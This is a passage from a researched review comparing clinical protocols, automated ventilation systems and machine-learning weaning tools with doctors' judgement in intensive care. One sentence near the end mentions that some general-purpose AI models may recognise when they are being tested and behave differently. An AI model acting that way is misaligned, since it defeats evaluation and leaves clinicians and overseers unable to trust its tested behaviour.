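Studies differ on how much the coma score helps predict whether patients can manage without the tube. Al-Husinat and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 928 patients in which low scores, thick secretions, an absent cough or gag reflex and an inability to follow commands all predicted failure. They also describe a French study by Godet and colleagues in which the movement part of the score did not predict failure, and patients with good airway reflexes could safely come off the ventilator even when barely conscious. In Seattle,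 a spontaneous cough and infrequent suctioning were associated with success, but 89% of patients with a weak or absent gag reflex managed without the tube. This casts some doubt on the Spanish score, which gives the gag reflex as much weight as the cough. Guidelines recommend a higher level of consciousness before weaning but give no threshold.

BIPER, a French trial, is one of two trials designed to provide better evidence. *Prevention of extubation failure in neurocritical care patients*, by Futier, Pereira and colleagues, describes how it compares a bedside score with usual care in patients who remain only partly conscious. Hospitals switch from one to the other in random order, as in SANDWICH. According to Decentrialz's *Trial to Improve Extubation Timing in Brain-Injured Patients*, extubation should go ahead if the score is above 9. This goes further than Namen's protocol, under which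 surgeons were told that a patient had passed but not what to do. If BIPER succeeds, it may be hard to tell whether the better information or the firmer instruction was responsible.

The other trial, NEURO-ETT, would address the question Coplin and colleagues raised. Syfrah (2020) lists a plan to randomise 332 patients in 14 Canadian hospitals. Half would have daily breathing trials and have the tube removed as soon as they could breathe alone and seemed able to protect their airway. The rest would have usual care. The trial was due to finish in January 2023, but Al-Husinat and colleagues, whose review cites work from 2026, still rely on observational evidence for prompt extubation.

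Protocols may lack useful information about other patients too. *Machine learning deems low-risk extubation failure as high in 18.7%* (Hornick, 2026) reports on a statistical model applied to adults who had come off the ventilator. The model rated 18.7% of them as high risk for needing the breathing tube again, even though they met the usual criteria for low risk. Whether the model or the criteria were right about those patients depends on how many of them needed the tube again.

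### A missing input or a case nobody foresaw?

Meehl's broken leg was a rare fact that no table would include. But the surgeons objected because of drowsiness, which is common after a brain injury and easy to measure. An objection raised after most successful breathing trials suggests a fault in the rule, which its writers can try to fix.

Some exceptions that would otherwise be left to a doctor's judgement can be written into the protocol. With a simple protocol, a doctor has to override the rule when an operation is planned. Coplin and colleagues wrote this exception into their criteria, so that no patient counted as ready if surgery under general anaesthetic was due within 72 hours. A protocol can also require staff to check swallowing in patients with brainstem injuries, who are sometimes awake and breathing well but unable to swallow safely.

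Changes meant to fix a protocol can also be mistakes. During the Spanish study, three patients developed noisy, obstructed breathing after extubation because of swelling in the throat. For the last 16 protocol patients, the investigators added a test of whether air could leak around the tube, and all 16 passed. But other studies of patients with brain injuries have found no link between this test and failed extubation. Three bad outcomes are memorable in a small unit, but they are little evidence for changing a rule, and each added test could delay extubation for a patient who is ready.

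Some exceptions are too rare to be worth adding to a protocol. Manno and colleagues required a body temperature below 38°C, because fever often means infection. One patient stayed at 38°C with no sign of infection, but had a tumour in the hypothalamus, the part of the brain that regulates temperature. The consultants concluded that the tumour was causing the fever, the doctor monitoring the trial agreed, and the patient took part. A unit that added hypothalamic tumours to its protocol might wait years for another such patient, and there would never be enough of them to test whether the exception was sound.

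## When did following a protocol harm patients?

The neurosurgeons' weaning protocol did not assess patients' consciousness or airway, but this did little visible harm because the surgeons could ignore the result and usually did. Elsewhere in intensive care, staff have followed a protocol faithfully and more of their patients have died. The best-documented cases involve blood sugar, fluids for severe infection, and the size of ventilator breaths.

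### A blood-sugar target that was too low

Critical illness often raises blood sugar, and patients with high blood sugar are more likely to die. In 2001 a trial of 1,548 patients on ventilators in a single surgical unit tested whether lowering blood sugar to normal with insulin would save lives. One group had a target of 80 to 110 milligrams per decilitre. The other received insulin only when the level passed 215, and staff then kept it between 180 and 200. During intensive care, 4.6% of the first group and 8.0% of the second died.

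A second trial at the same centre, with 1,200 medical patients, found no fall in deaths. Professional organisations recommended tight control anyway, and hospitals adopted it fairly quickly, according to *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults*. *Benefits and risks of tight glucose control in critically ill adults* (2008) traced two of the recommendations "largely" to the 2001 trial. *Quantity Over Quality* describes how tight control became a measure of hospital quality for surgical patients and then spread to units with other kinds of patients.

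A much larger trial, NICE-SUGAR, gave the opposite result. Finfer, Chittock and colleagues (2009), in *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients*, randomly assigned 6,104 adults in 42 hospitals to a blood sugar target of either 81 to 108 or 180 or less. Staff in both groups adjusted insulin using a computerised algorithm, so the trial compared two protocols, not a protocol with doctors' judgement. Within 90 days, 829 of 3,010 patients on tight control had died (27.5%), compared with 751 of 3,012 on the looser target (24.9%), or one extra death for every 38 patients on tight control. Blood sugar fell dangerously low in 6.8% of the tight-control group and 0.5% of the other.

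Finfer and colleagues could not tell whether the harm came from the lower blood sugar itself, the larger insulin doses, the episodes of very low blood sugar or something particular to their trial. Doctors withdrew 115 patients from the tight protocol and 48 from the looser one. They were evidently warier of the tight target, but still withdrew fewer than 4% of the patients assigned to it.

The two trials may disagree partly because they compared tight control with different alternatives. The 2001 comparison group had much higher blood sugar than the looser group in NICE-SUGAR, so the first trial may have shown that very high sugar is harmful without showing that a normal level is best. The results may also differ because some earlier trials fed many patients through a vein. Gunst, Debaveye and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Blood-Glucose Control without Early Parenteral Nutrition in the ICU*,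 withheld such feeding for a week in 9,230 patients and used an algorithm that rarely let sugar fall too low. Within 90 days, 10.5% of patients with tight control and 10.1% of those without it had died.

Later evidence also suggests that tight glucose control did less harm than NICE-SUGAR found. *A patient-level meta-analysis of intensive glucose control in critically ill adults* (Adigbli, Li and colleagues, 2024) pooled the records of 14,171 patients from 20 trials. In hospital, 27.3% of patients died with tight control and 26.8% without it, and the plausible effect ranged from 4% fewer deaths to 7% more. NICE-SUGAR found an increase of about 10%, just outside that range, but it counted deaths over 90 days rather than in hospital. The main evidence against tight control is now that it has no clear benefit and makes severe low blood sugar more than three times as common.

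Seven in eight of the NICE-SUGAR patients were treated in Australia and New Zealand, where doctors had never adopted the recommended target. *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand* found that the trial's looser protocol was almost identical to their usual care. NICE-SUGAR therefore also gives some indirect evidence about judgement, because these doctors had collectively declined to follow an official rule and their patients were probably no worse off.

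### A sepsis protocol that stopped helping

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure can collapse. Early goal-directed therapy is a protocol for the first six hours of treatment. Staff give fluid until the pressure in a large vein near the heart reaches a set range, then give drugs to keep up the blood pressure. If the blood returning to the heart is less than 70% saturated with oxygen, they transfuse red blood cells, and if that isn't enough, they give dobutamine, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat (Washington University in St. Louis, *Critical Review Form*, 2018).

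Rivers and colleagues compared this protocol with standard therapy in *Early goal-directed therapy in the treatment of severe sepsis and septic shock* (2001). The death rate was 16 percentage points lower with the protocol, and international guidelines came to recommend it. Three large trials later tested it again.

The first trial, ProCESS, tested whether the result would hold elsewhere and whether every part of the protocol was necessary (Cabrera and Pinsky, 2015, *Management of septic shock*). It had three groups: the full protocol, a simpler protocol with less invasive monitoring, and usual care. *Microcirculatory perfusion disturbances in septic shock* describes this usual care as free of "any protocol or prompts", which makes ProCESS an unusually clean comparison with judgement. In the 31 American hospitals that took part, the full protocol saved no more lives than either alternative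 (NEJM Journal Watch). The second and third trials, ARISE (NEJM Journal Watch) and ProMISe (*Trial of early goal directed resuscitation for septic shock*), compared the protocol with whatever treatment the clinicians chose.

| Trial | Where | Patients | Deaths, protocol v other care | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers, 2001 | One US emergency department | 263 | 30.5% v 46.5% | In hospital |
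| ARISE, 2014 | 51 sites in five countries | 1,600 | 18.6% v 18.8% | 90 days |
| ProMISe, 2015 | 56 English hospitals | 1,260 | 29.5% v 29.2% | 90 days |

A likely reason is that doctors had already adopted much of the protocol. The University of Maryland notes that usual care had changed greatly since 2001. The Hospitalist's *Does EGDT for sepsis reduce mortality at 90 days* reports that both groups in ProMISe received similar treatment, apart from the monitoring of pressure and oxygen in the large vein. If so, the later trials tested only the remaining difference between the protocol and usual care, as the weaning trial at Johns Hopkins may also have done.

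But the first trial may also have exaggerated the benefit. It was small and ran in a single department, and such trials can show large effects by chance. The death rate under ordinary care was far lower in ARISE than in the 2001 trial, which fits with care having improved, but the patients and hospitals also differed. Either way, by then the protocol added work without improving survival. WikEM's *EBQ:ProMISe Trial* notes that patients on the protocol stayed slightly longer in intensive care.

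### The same idea without ventilators

Doctors in Zambia gave sepsis patients much less fluid than guidelines advised. *Clinical characteristics, management, and outcomes of sepsis in Lusaka, Zambia* found that 84% of patients received a litre or less in the first six hours, and that 40% died in hospital. A protocol that ensured early fluids looked like an obvious improvement.

*Effect of an Early Resuscitation Protocol on In-hospital Mortality Among Adults* (Andrews, Semler and colleagues, 2017) compared a sepsis protocol with doctors' own judgement at a large Zambian hospital. The researchers randomly assigned 212 adults with sepsis and low blood pressure to one or the other, and analysed 209. Patients on the protocol received two litres of fluid in the first hour and up to two more litres over the next four hours. After each litre, staff checked the patient's breathing, blood oxygen and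 neck veins, which swell when the circulation is overfull, and stopped the fluid if any of these passed a set limit. If blood pressure stayed low, they gave dopamine, a drug that raises it.

Of the 106 patients on the protocol, 51 (48.1%) died in hospital, compared with 34 of the 103 (33.0%) in usual care. The plausible range for the difference is 2 to 28 percentage points, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

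Andrews and colleagues suggest that the fluid built up in patients' lungs. Breathing or blood oxygen worsened in 36% of the protocol group and 22% of the usual-care group. Most of the patients were young and malnourished, and nine in ten had HIV. The original protocol assumed that patients who deteriorated this way could be put on a ventilator, as many would have been in a richer hospital. These wards had no ventilators, and only one of the 209 patients was treated in intensive care.

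The original protocol measured pressure through a tube in a large vein, but the hospital had to check for swollen neck veins instead. This was a poor safeguard, because swollen neck veins led staff to stop the fluid in only nine patients, while worsening breathing or oxygen levels led them to stop it in 32. Dopamine, the only drug available for raising blood pressure, may also have added to the deaths, because patients in other studies have done worse on it than on norepinephrine, another drug used for this purpose.

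Lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues are short of oxygen, fell faster on the protocol than under usual care, so a doctor watching the patients' blood tests might have thought the protocol was working. Blood pressure after six hours was almost the same in both groups.

The trial took place in one hospital, and staff knew which treatment each patient received. At the start, twice as many protocol patients as usual-care patients had raised pressure in their neck veins, which might have made extra fluid more dangerous for them, although more usual-care patients had reduced consciousness. Andrews and colleagues consider the differences between the groups too small to explain the deaths. An earlier trial in African children with severe infections also found more deaths with rapid fluids, so chance is a less likely explanation.

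### Small breaths for damaged lungs and for injured brains

The ARDS Network trial, published in 2000, is the best-known case of a strict protocol saving lives in intensive care. It enrolled 861 patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) or a milder form of the same lung failure. Large breaths can overstretch the parts of a damaged lung that still fill with air, so the trial compared breaths of 6 millilitres per kilogram of body weight with the traditional 12. In the group given smaller breaths, 31.0% of patients died, compared with 39.8% in the other group. Both groups were treated by protocol, so the trial did not test a protocol against clinicians' own judgement.

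The weight in the rule is a prediction from height, because lungs do not grow when a person gains fat. For men, Grieco, Stronati and colleagues (2026), in *Respiratory mechanics modifies the impact of ventilator settings on clinical outcome*, give the formula as

predicted weight (kg) = 50 + 0.91 × (height in cm − 152.4)

A man who is 178 cm tall has a predicted weight of 73 kg, so he should get breaths of about 440 millilitres. If he weighs 100 kg and a doctor uses his actual weight instead, he gets 600 millilitres, or more than 8 millilitres per predicted kilogram.

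Following the rule can also mean accepting worse blood tests. Smaller breaths clear less carbon dioxide, which makes the blood more acidic. *Pressure and Volume Limited Ventilation for the Ventilatory Management of Patients*, a review of ten trials of gentler ventilation, confirmed this effect. A doctor trying to correct it would have been tempted to make the breaths larger again. Across the trials, gentler ventilation reduced deaths by about 16%, but the plausible range ran from a 30% reduction to none. According to the review, the average may also be too favourable because three trials stopped early when results looked good.

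*Brain-lung crosstalk* notes that the major ARDS trials had excluded patients with neurological disease. These patients were a particular concern because carbon dioxide widens the arteries of the brain. *Beyond the Lungs* (Silva, Chiumello and colleagues, 2025) reports that blood flow to the brain changes by about 3% for each millimetre of mercury (mmHg) of carbon dioxide, so a rise of 10 mmHg would increase flow by roughly 30%. Because the skull can't expand, half a millilitre of extra blood can raise the pressure inside it by 1 mmHg.

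*Lung-Protective Mechanical Ventilation in Patients with Severe Acute Brain Injury* (2024) reports the PROLABI trial, which tested the gentler approach in 190 patients with brain injuries who did not have ARDS. It too compared two set strategies. One group received breaths averaging 6.6 millilitres per kilogram, with a higher pressure held in the lungs between breaths, and the other received breaths averaging 8.5. Of the patients given smaller breaths, 28.9% died, compared with 15.1% of those given larger ones. More patients in the smaller-breath group also remained dependent on the ventilator (42.3% against 27.9%).

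The trial stopped when its funding ended, after enrolling 36% of its planned 524 patients. Silva and colleagues warn that a difference in such a small trial could be due to chance, and the result is compatible with anything from a 6% increase in the risk of death to more than a tripling. By contrast, *Low-Tidal-Volume Ventilation and Mortality in Patients With Acute Brain Injury*, an observational study, associated breaths of 8 millilitres per kilogram or less with fewer deaths.

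A study by Grieco and colleagues may explain why these results differ. In records from 1,158 patients with brain injuries, larger breaths were associated with lower mortality when the lungs were easy to inflate, but not when they were stiff. The study's model estimated the best breath size at 11.4 millilitres per kilogram for lungs that were very easy to inflate and 4.4 for very stiff ones. Doctors chose the settings instead of assigning them at random, so these figures can't justify a new rule. But they suggest how a single target for breath size could help patients with stiff, damaged lungs and harm those with healthy lungs.

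### What consistency does

If a rule changes each patient's chance of dying by *d*, and staff follow it for a share *c* of *N* patients, the expected change in the number of deaths is

*N* × *c* × *d*

If the NICE-SUGAR figures are taken at face value, tight control of blood sugar in 10,000 patients would cause 260 extra deaths if staff always followed the rule and 104 if they followed it for 40% of patients. On the ARDS Network's figures, full compliance with its protocol would prevent 880 deaths in the same number of patients, and 40% compliance would prevent 352. Both calculations assume that the patients for whom staff skip the rule are typical. Departing from a rule at random therefore reduces the harm of a bad rule and the benefit of a good one by the same proportion. Doctors can do better than this only by choosing the right cases in which to depart from the rule.

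A harmful rule is also easier to detect when doctors follow it consistently. If doctors in NICE-SUGAR had followed the protocol only 40% of the time, the difference in deaths would have been about one percentage point instead of 2.6, and the trial would have needed around 38,000 patients to detect it as reliably. If each doctor had chosen their own target, the trial would have had no single practice to test.

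No doctor could have found this harm by experience. In a unit that treats 100 such patients a year, about 25 would die with the looser target and 27 or 28 with the tight one, but chance commonly moves the yearly count by four in either direction. Finding the harm required a trial, and a trial needs doctors who are still willing to use the alternative. NICE-SUGAR could not enrol 1,094 eligible patients because their doctors objected. It could recruit the rest largely because many units had not yet adopted the recommended target as routine. In 2011, ten years after the first trial, the American College of Physicians advised against tight control.

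## What changes when a machine applies the rule or learns its own?

In SANDWICH, the British trial in children's units, staff missed most of the breathing trials that were due. A computer built into the ventilator doesn't skip steps at night or when the unit is busy, but it follows a bad rule just as reliably as a good one. Systems that learn from data raise a different problem, because a computer derives their rule from the records of past patients rather than a person writing it.

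### How SmartCare weans a patient

SmartCare, made by Dräger, is the closed-loop weaning system that researchers have tested most often. It controls pressure support, the push of air that a ventilator adds whenever the patient starts a breath. *A randomised, controlled trial of conventional versus automated weaning from mechanical ventilation* (Rose, Presneill and colleagues, 2008) describes how it works.

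Every two or five minutes, SmartCare measures how fast the patient is breathing, how large the breaths are and how much carbon dioxide they contain. It then classifies the result. For most patients, the "zone of comfort" is 12 to 30 breaths a minute of more than 300 millilitres each, with carbon dioxide below a set limit. While the patient stays in the zone, the system gradually lowers the support. If the patient leaves the zone, the system can raise the support again.

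Suppose the man with pneumonia takes 24 breaths a minute of 400 millilitres each. He is in the zone, so SmartCare reduces the support. If he then speeds up to 34 breaths of 250 millilitres, he has left the zone, and SmartCare increases the support again. Once he is comfortable at the lowest setting, SmartCare keeps him there for an observation period that serves as a breathing trial. If he gets through it, SmartCare shows a message advising staff to consider taking him off the ventilator.

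SmartCare applies its rule for changing the level of support without approval, unless staff switch it off. For extubation, it can only prompt staff.

### SmartCare against doctors, nurses and physiotherapists

In the first large trial, patients came off the ventilator sooner when a machine managed their weaning. In 2006 Lellouche and colleagues compared SmartCare with weaning by doctors who followed local guidelines, in 144 patients from five European units. Rose and colleagues report that the median weaning time was three days with SmartCare and five without, and that total time on the ventilator was 7.5 days with SmartCare and 12 without. In the comparison group, staff at one hospital checked once a day whether patients were ready for extubation, and staff at the others checked two or three times a day.

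Rose and colleagues repeated the comparison with 102 patients at the Royal Melbourne Hospital, where each patient had their own nurse on every shift. Most of these nurses had a specialist qualification, and they could adjust the ventilator as often as they liked, without a written protocol. SmartCare changed the support a median of 34 times per patient, compared with seven for the nurses. But patients took about as long to come off the ventilator successfully, with a median of 43 hours under SmartCare and 40 under the nurses. The trial was too small to rule out a useful gain from SmartCare, and its patients were younger than those in the European trial and more often had injuries.

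The Melbourne figures also show that SmartCare could have removed little of the wait, because much of it came after the stage that the machine controls. Patients under the nurses' care took a median of eight hours to reach the low settings at which SmartCare would recommend separation, but they came off the ventilator only after 40 hours. In the SmartCare group, 31 of the 51 patients stayed on the ventilator for more than an hour after reaching that point. The most common reason was a low level of consciousness. For seven patients, the reason was organisational, such as no senior doctor being available to put the tube back if necessary. More frequent adjustments to the ventilator would not have solved either problem.

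*Smart Care™ versus respiratory physiotherapy–driven manual weaning for critically ill adult patients* (Taniguchi, Victor and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial of 70 patients in a São Paulo unit that had physiotherapists on duty day and night. Weaning was faster with the physiotherapists' own protocol, taking a median of 60 minutes, compared with 110 minutes with SmartCare. The physiotherapists were willing to remove the tube at higher levels of ventilator support, whereas SmartCare usually lowered the support further first. Two patients in each group needed the tube put back.

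The 50-minute delay was short compared with the roughly four days patients had spent on the ventilator, and total ventilation time was similar in the two groups. All the patients had passed a daily readiness assessment before entering the trial, so SmartCare could not have identified any whom staff had overlooked. More patients in the SmartCare group had complications such as bleeding, which may explain some of the delay.

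One patient in the SmartCare group was agitated and breathing fast, so the system increased the support unnecessarily. A physiotherapist can see that a patient is agitated, but SmartCare measures only the breathing. Taniguchi and colleagues mention an earlier case in which a child's pain had the same effect. The system also depends on its sensors, and faulty carbon dioxide cables in two of the six ventilators prevented it from lowering the support until staff replaced the cables.

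A computer can also apply a weaning protocol without controlling the ventilator. In *A computer-driven ventilator liberation protocol in pediatric patients*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested software that screened children's records at eight every morning and alerted the research team to those who met written criteria. Staff then did the breathing trial, and if the child passed, the software recommended extubation to the doctor. Doctors declined the first recommendation for two of the 20 children in the software group. These children spent a median of 95 hours on the ventilator, compared with 113 hours under usual care, but the study included only 40 children, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues estimate that a proper test would need 375 children.

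### What the pooled trials of automated weaning found

*Automated versus non-automated weaning for reducing the duration of mechanical ventilation* (Rose, Schultz and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 21 trials, with 1,676 patients, of SmartCare and similar automated systems, which wean patients off ventilators. In the 16 trials that reported weaning time, automation shortened it by 30%, with a plausible range of 13% to 45%. A patient who would otherwise take 24 hours to wean would finish about seven hours sooner. Total time on the ventilator fell by 10%. The review found no clear effect on deaths or reintubations.

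Results varied widely between trials for weaning time (*I*-squared was 87%) but not for total time on the ventilator (0%). The smaller figure, for total ventilator time, is therefore a better guide to what a hospital might gain. SmartCare shortened weaning by 28%, whereas a system called adaptive support ventilation made almost no difference, perhaps because researchers had tested it mostly in surgical patients, who usually wean quickly anyway.

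In 16 of the 21 trials, staff in the comparison group followed a protocol. If automation helps mainly by applying a rule reliably, its advantage over a protocol should be smaller than its advantage over usual care. The evidence on this is mixed. When the reviewers measured time in hours, automated systems saved about 30 hours compared with usual care and showed no clear saving compared with protocols. But the review's main analysis, which used percentages, found no such difference between the two comparisons.

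### PROMIZING and ACTiVE

Two much larger trials have since compared automated ventilation with carefully managed conventional ventilation. *Proportional-Assist Ventilation for Minimizing the Duration of Mechanical Ventilation* (Bosma, 2025) reports the first, PROMIZING. In proportional assist, staff set the share of the breathing work that the ventilator does, so it gives more help when the patient makes more effort. Ordinary pressure support adds the same pressure to every breath. The researchers hoped that proportional assist would keep the breathing muscles working at a healthy level, so that patients would recover sooner.

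Proportional assist ventilation did not speed up weaning. Among 573 patients in seven countries, the median time to successful separation from the ventilator was 7.3 days with proportional assist and 6.8 days with pressure support. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the data are compatible with anything from proportional assist saving three days to it adding three and a half. Staff in both groups checked daily whether patients were ready for a breathing trial, so the machine automated the help with each breath but not the decision to wean.

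Smaller trials had been more encouraging. *Impact of Proportional Assist Ventilation Versus Pressure Support Ventilation on Adult Liberation* notes that earlier reviews suggested a saving of one or two days with proportional assist, possibly because trials with disappointing results were not published. *Effect of proportional assist ventilation plus versus pressure support ventilation* pooled seven trials and found that slightly more patients weaned successfully with proportional assist, but weaning took just as long.

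The second large trial, ACTiVE, tested a system that automates much more. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE* explains that staff first choose a preset for the patient's condition, such as severe lung failure or brain injury. The system then controls carbon dioxide by adjusting the size and rate of the breaths, and blood oxygen by adjusting the oxygen supply and the pressure held in the lungs. It reduces its help as the patient starts to breathe alone, and it can run a breathing trial if clinicians want one. Clinicians can override its settings at any time, and they decide on extubation.

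*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports results for 1,201 patients in the Netherlands and Switzerland. The main measure was how many of the first 28 days a patient was alive and off the ventilator, with patients who died counted as zero. The median was 16.7 days with the closed-loop system and 16.3 with conventional ventilation, a difference that chance could explain. Deaths were also similar. Survivors spent a median of 3.3 days on the ventilator in the closed-loop group and 2.6 in the other group, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 1.4 extra days with the closed-loop system.

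The closed-loop system kept patients within the target ranges for breath size, pressure, oxygen and carbon dioxide more of the time. The Bottom Line points out that researchers had enough data to measure this in only 13% of patients, who may not be typical of the rest. Even if the improvement held for all patients, it may have been too small to affect survival or recovery. Improving a measurement also does not guarantee that patients do better. In the Zambian sepsis trial, lactate improved faster in patients on the protocol, but more of them died.

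ACTiVE also set a demanding comparison, because staff in the conventional group followed a protocol for gentle ventilation and assessed patients at least three times a day for a move to lighter support. Clinicians in both groups decided when to remove the breathing tube. If those decisions account for much of the time patients spend on a ventilator, as they seem to have done in Melbourne, even a machine that controls oxygen perfectly will not shorten that time much.

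### Would a tie count in the machine's favour?

Grove and Meehl argued that when a formula and an expert predict equally well, the formula should be used because it is usually cheaper. In *Beyond equipoise*, Schultz, Buiteman-Kruizinga and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for automated ventilation. They argue that two methods that lead to the same number of deaths are not equivalent if one needs twice as much nursing time, because a hospital short of nurses may have to close beds. The PROMIZING and ACTiVE trials did not measure staff workload, which Schultz and colleagues want future trials to treat as a main outcome. Four of the five authors also worked on ACTiVE, so they are partly criticising their own trial.

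They do not claim that automation saves work. It might save work by making adjustments that nurses would otherwise make, but staff also need training and have to check its work. The nearest evidence from PROMIZING is discouraging. Clinicians rated proportional assist easy to use on 76% of days, compared with 92% for ordinary pressure support. However, ease of use is not the same as workload, and most staff were probably more familiar with pressure support.

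A planned trial called REALVENT will measure perceived workload when an algorithm gives staff feedback on their ventilator settings. According to *Real-time algorithm-driven ventilation feedback to improve lung-protective ventilation in patients with ARDS*, only staff in the group with the algorithm will fill in the questionnaire, so the trial will not show whether the algorithm made their work easier.

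### Systems that learn from patient records

SmartCare applies a rule that people wrote. In machine learning, a computer fits a rule to past cases, such as patients who did or did not need the breathing tube put back. Researchers have long built rules from data, as Yang and Tobin did when they chose their threshold of 105. Newer systems can combine many more measurements, in ways no one specified in advance.

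*Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* describes one such system, developed by Liu and colleagues. Its first stage uses 25 facts about a patient, including vital signs and ventilator settings, to predict whether the patient can move from full support to breathing with help. The second uses 20 facts to predict whether the patient can come off the ventilator.

Few researchers have tested whether such predictions help patients. In *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*, Gupta, Pearce and colleagues (2025) searched the literature up to January 2025. Among 5,987 records, they found six studies that compared patients or families with access to a learned system's support against a control group, and four of these studies were about weaning.

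| Study | Patients | Design | Change in days on the ventilator (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu, 2013 | 312 | Randomised | 5.2 fewer (3.0 to 7.6 fewer) |
| Liao, 2022 | 115 | Before and after | 0.5 fewer (range not reported) |
| Liu, 2022 | 167 | Before and after | 0.9 fewer (2.8 fewer to 1.0 more) |
| Lin, 2024 | 2,536 | Before and after | 0.65 fewer (1.3 fewer to 0.02 more) |

Hsu's trial is the best evidence that a learned system can shorten ventilation. But it took place in one Taiwanese hospital in 2008 and 2009. Its patients had already spent at least three weeks on a ventilator, so the result may not apply to a patient on day five. The trial also did not clearly show that more patients weaned successfully.

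The other three studies, all from another centre in Taiwan, compared patients before and after the hospital introduced a system, so other changes could explain the results. In Lin's study, patients left hospital 3.9 days earlier but spent only 0.65 fewer days on the ventilator, so a weaning tool is unlikely to have caused all of the reduction in hospital stay. The study ran from 2019 to 2023, when the pandemic was changing who needed intensive care and how hospitals treated them.

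Later accounts can make such findings sound firmer than they are. *Smart ICUs* reports that a two-stage system was associated with 21 fewer hours on the ventilator and describes this as "a meaningful impact on patient outcomes". This appears to be Liu's 0.9-day reduction, a result also compatible with an extra day on the ventilator. Only a quarter of the unit's doctors told Liu and colleagues that they used the system regularly.

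None of the six studies reported whether the AI had made errors. Most also didn't report whether clinicians followed its advice, or what happened to patients when they didn't. The studies therefore can't show whether clinicians' overrides improved on the AI's recommendations.

Searches of PubMed, the main index of medical research, found no later randomised trial of machine-learning advice on weaning or extubation, although one may have appeared elsewhere. Much of the newer work covers only prediction. For example, Qiu, Tang and colleagues (2026) set out to build and validate a model in *Machine learning-driven prediction model for successful weaning of patients from mechanical ventilation*, but accurate predictions do not show that patients will come off the ventilator sooner.

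*Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)* describes an international study of AI advice on ventilator settings. Its main measure is how much of the time clinicians' settings match the AI's recommendations. High agreement would suggest the advice is reasonable, but it would also mean the AI had little to add. If agreement is low, either the AI or the clinicians could be wrong, and only patients' outcomes can show which.

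Other systems use equations for how the body works instead of learning from past cases. *Intensive Care Weaning (iCareWean) protocol on weaning from mechanical ventilation* (Vizcaychipi, Martins and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of software that fits a mathematical model of the lungs and blood to each patient. The software simulates changes to the ventilator settings and recommends the settings that best balance the risks, such as weakening the breathing muscles with too much help or exhausting them with too little. Staff apply the recommended settings by hand.

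The trial planned to enrol 274 patients, enough to detect a reduction in ventilation time of about two days. If ventilation times have a standard deviation of seven days, as Vizcaychipi and colleagues assumed, a trial would need about 3,600 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a reduction as small as Lin's 0.65 days. No randomised trial in Gupta's review is close to that size. Lin's study had 2,536 patients, but they were not randomly assigned.

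### How far the evidence on protocols carries over

The trials of weaning protocols give some reason to expect learned systems to help. Ely's protocol worked largely by getting someone to test patients who were ready, and an AI system that alerts staff could do the same. But if the AI beats usual care in a trial, the benefit may come from the alerts rather than from what the system learned, and a printed checklist might have done as well. To find out whether the learning adds anything, researchers would need to compare the AI with a written protocol that prompts staff equally often.

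The protocol trials provide much less evidence on whether the advice would be sound. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in acute respiratory distress syndrome management* notes that extubation models typically learn from hospital records and large public databases. These records show what happened to the patients whom doctors chose to extubate, but not what would have happened to the others if extubated.

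Suppose 100 patients look identical in the records, but 60 have a strong cough and 40 a weak one, which nobody wrote down. Doctors remove the breathing tube from the 60 with a strong cough, and 54 of them (90%) manage without it. Had the doctors removed it from the other 40, only 24 (60%) would have managed. A model trained on these records would predict a 90% chance of success for all 100 patients, but the true figure is 78% overall and 60% for those with a weak cough. A doctor who overrides the model because of a weak cough is using information that the records left out. Cough strength is not among the listed inputs of any of the four weaning tools in Gupta's review.

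A model can also learn doctors' delays. The first stage of Liu's system predicts whether a patient will move to lighter support, which depends partly on when doctors try it. If doctors usually wait until morning, the model may learn that patients are unlikely to move to lighter support at night, even when they could. Goldberg's formulas beat the clinicians they imitated because the formulas removed inconsistency, but copying clinicians consistently does not correct a mistake that all the clinicians make.

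Omissions can be harder to spot in a learned system than in a fixed rule. The neurosurgeons in Namen's trial could see that the protocol ignored consciousness. But a doctor can read a learned system's list of 25 inputs and still not know how it combines them for a particular patient. Some learned rules, such as a weighted sum, are simple enough to read, and Qiu and colleagues aimed for a model doctors could interpret. The later Taiwanese systems also let doctors change an input, such as how often staff suctioned the airway, and see how the prediction changed.

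That input also shows why a system may work less well in a new hospital. How often staff suction a patient depends on the patient's secretions, but also on local habits and how many nurses are on duty, so the same patient could get a different prediction in another unit. Written protocols have this problem too, as the Zambian trial showed when doctors used a sepsis protocol on wards without ventilators. But a reader of that protocol could identify the step that assumed a ventilator would be available.

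A hospital can use a written protocol exactly as a trial tested it. But developers may retrain a learned system on new data, and a trial of the old version does not show that the new one is safe. Keeping the old version is also risky because, as Recht warns, a rule can become less accurate as patients and treatments change.

Relying on a trial also means assuming that the system will behave the same way afterwards. This is reasonable for a model that turns 20 measurements into a probability, as long as no one changes it. It is less safe for general-purpose AI models, because some can recognise when they are being tested and might then behave differently. If a hospital wanted such a model to advise on ventilation, good results on staged cases would be weak evidence of how it would behave on the ward.

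## Do experts with AI advice do better than the expert or the AI alone?

Doctors with an AI's advice may do better than doctors without it and still do worse than the AI alone. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs to compare doctors with and without the advice. To find out whether letting doctors overrule the AI improves results, it needs to compare doctors who have the advice with the AI alone, because a doctor who had to accept every recommendation would score the same as the AI. The usual weaning trial lacks this second comparison, but many experiments with AI include it.

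### Two comparisons with opposite results

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and people with the AI. The results are given in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64, so the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people with AI scored 0.23 lower than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever had done better (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

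The second comparison is slightly unfair to the combination. When people and AI are about equally good, luck helps decide which scores higher in a given experiment, and the combination is then compared with the luckier one. Luck matters much less when one is clearly better than the other.

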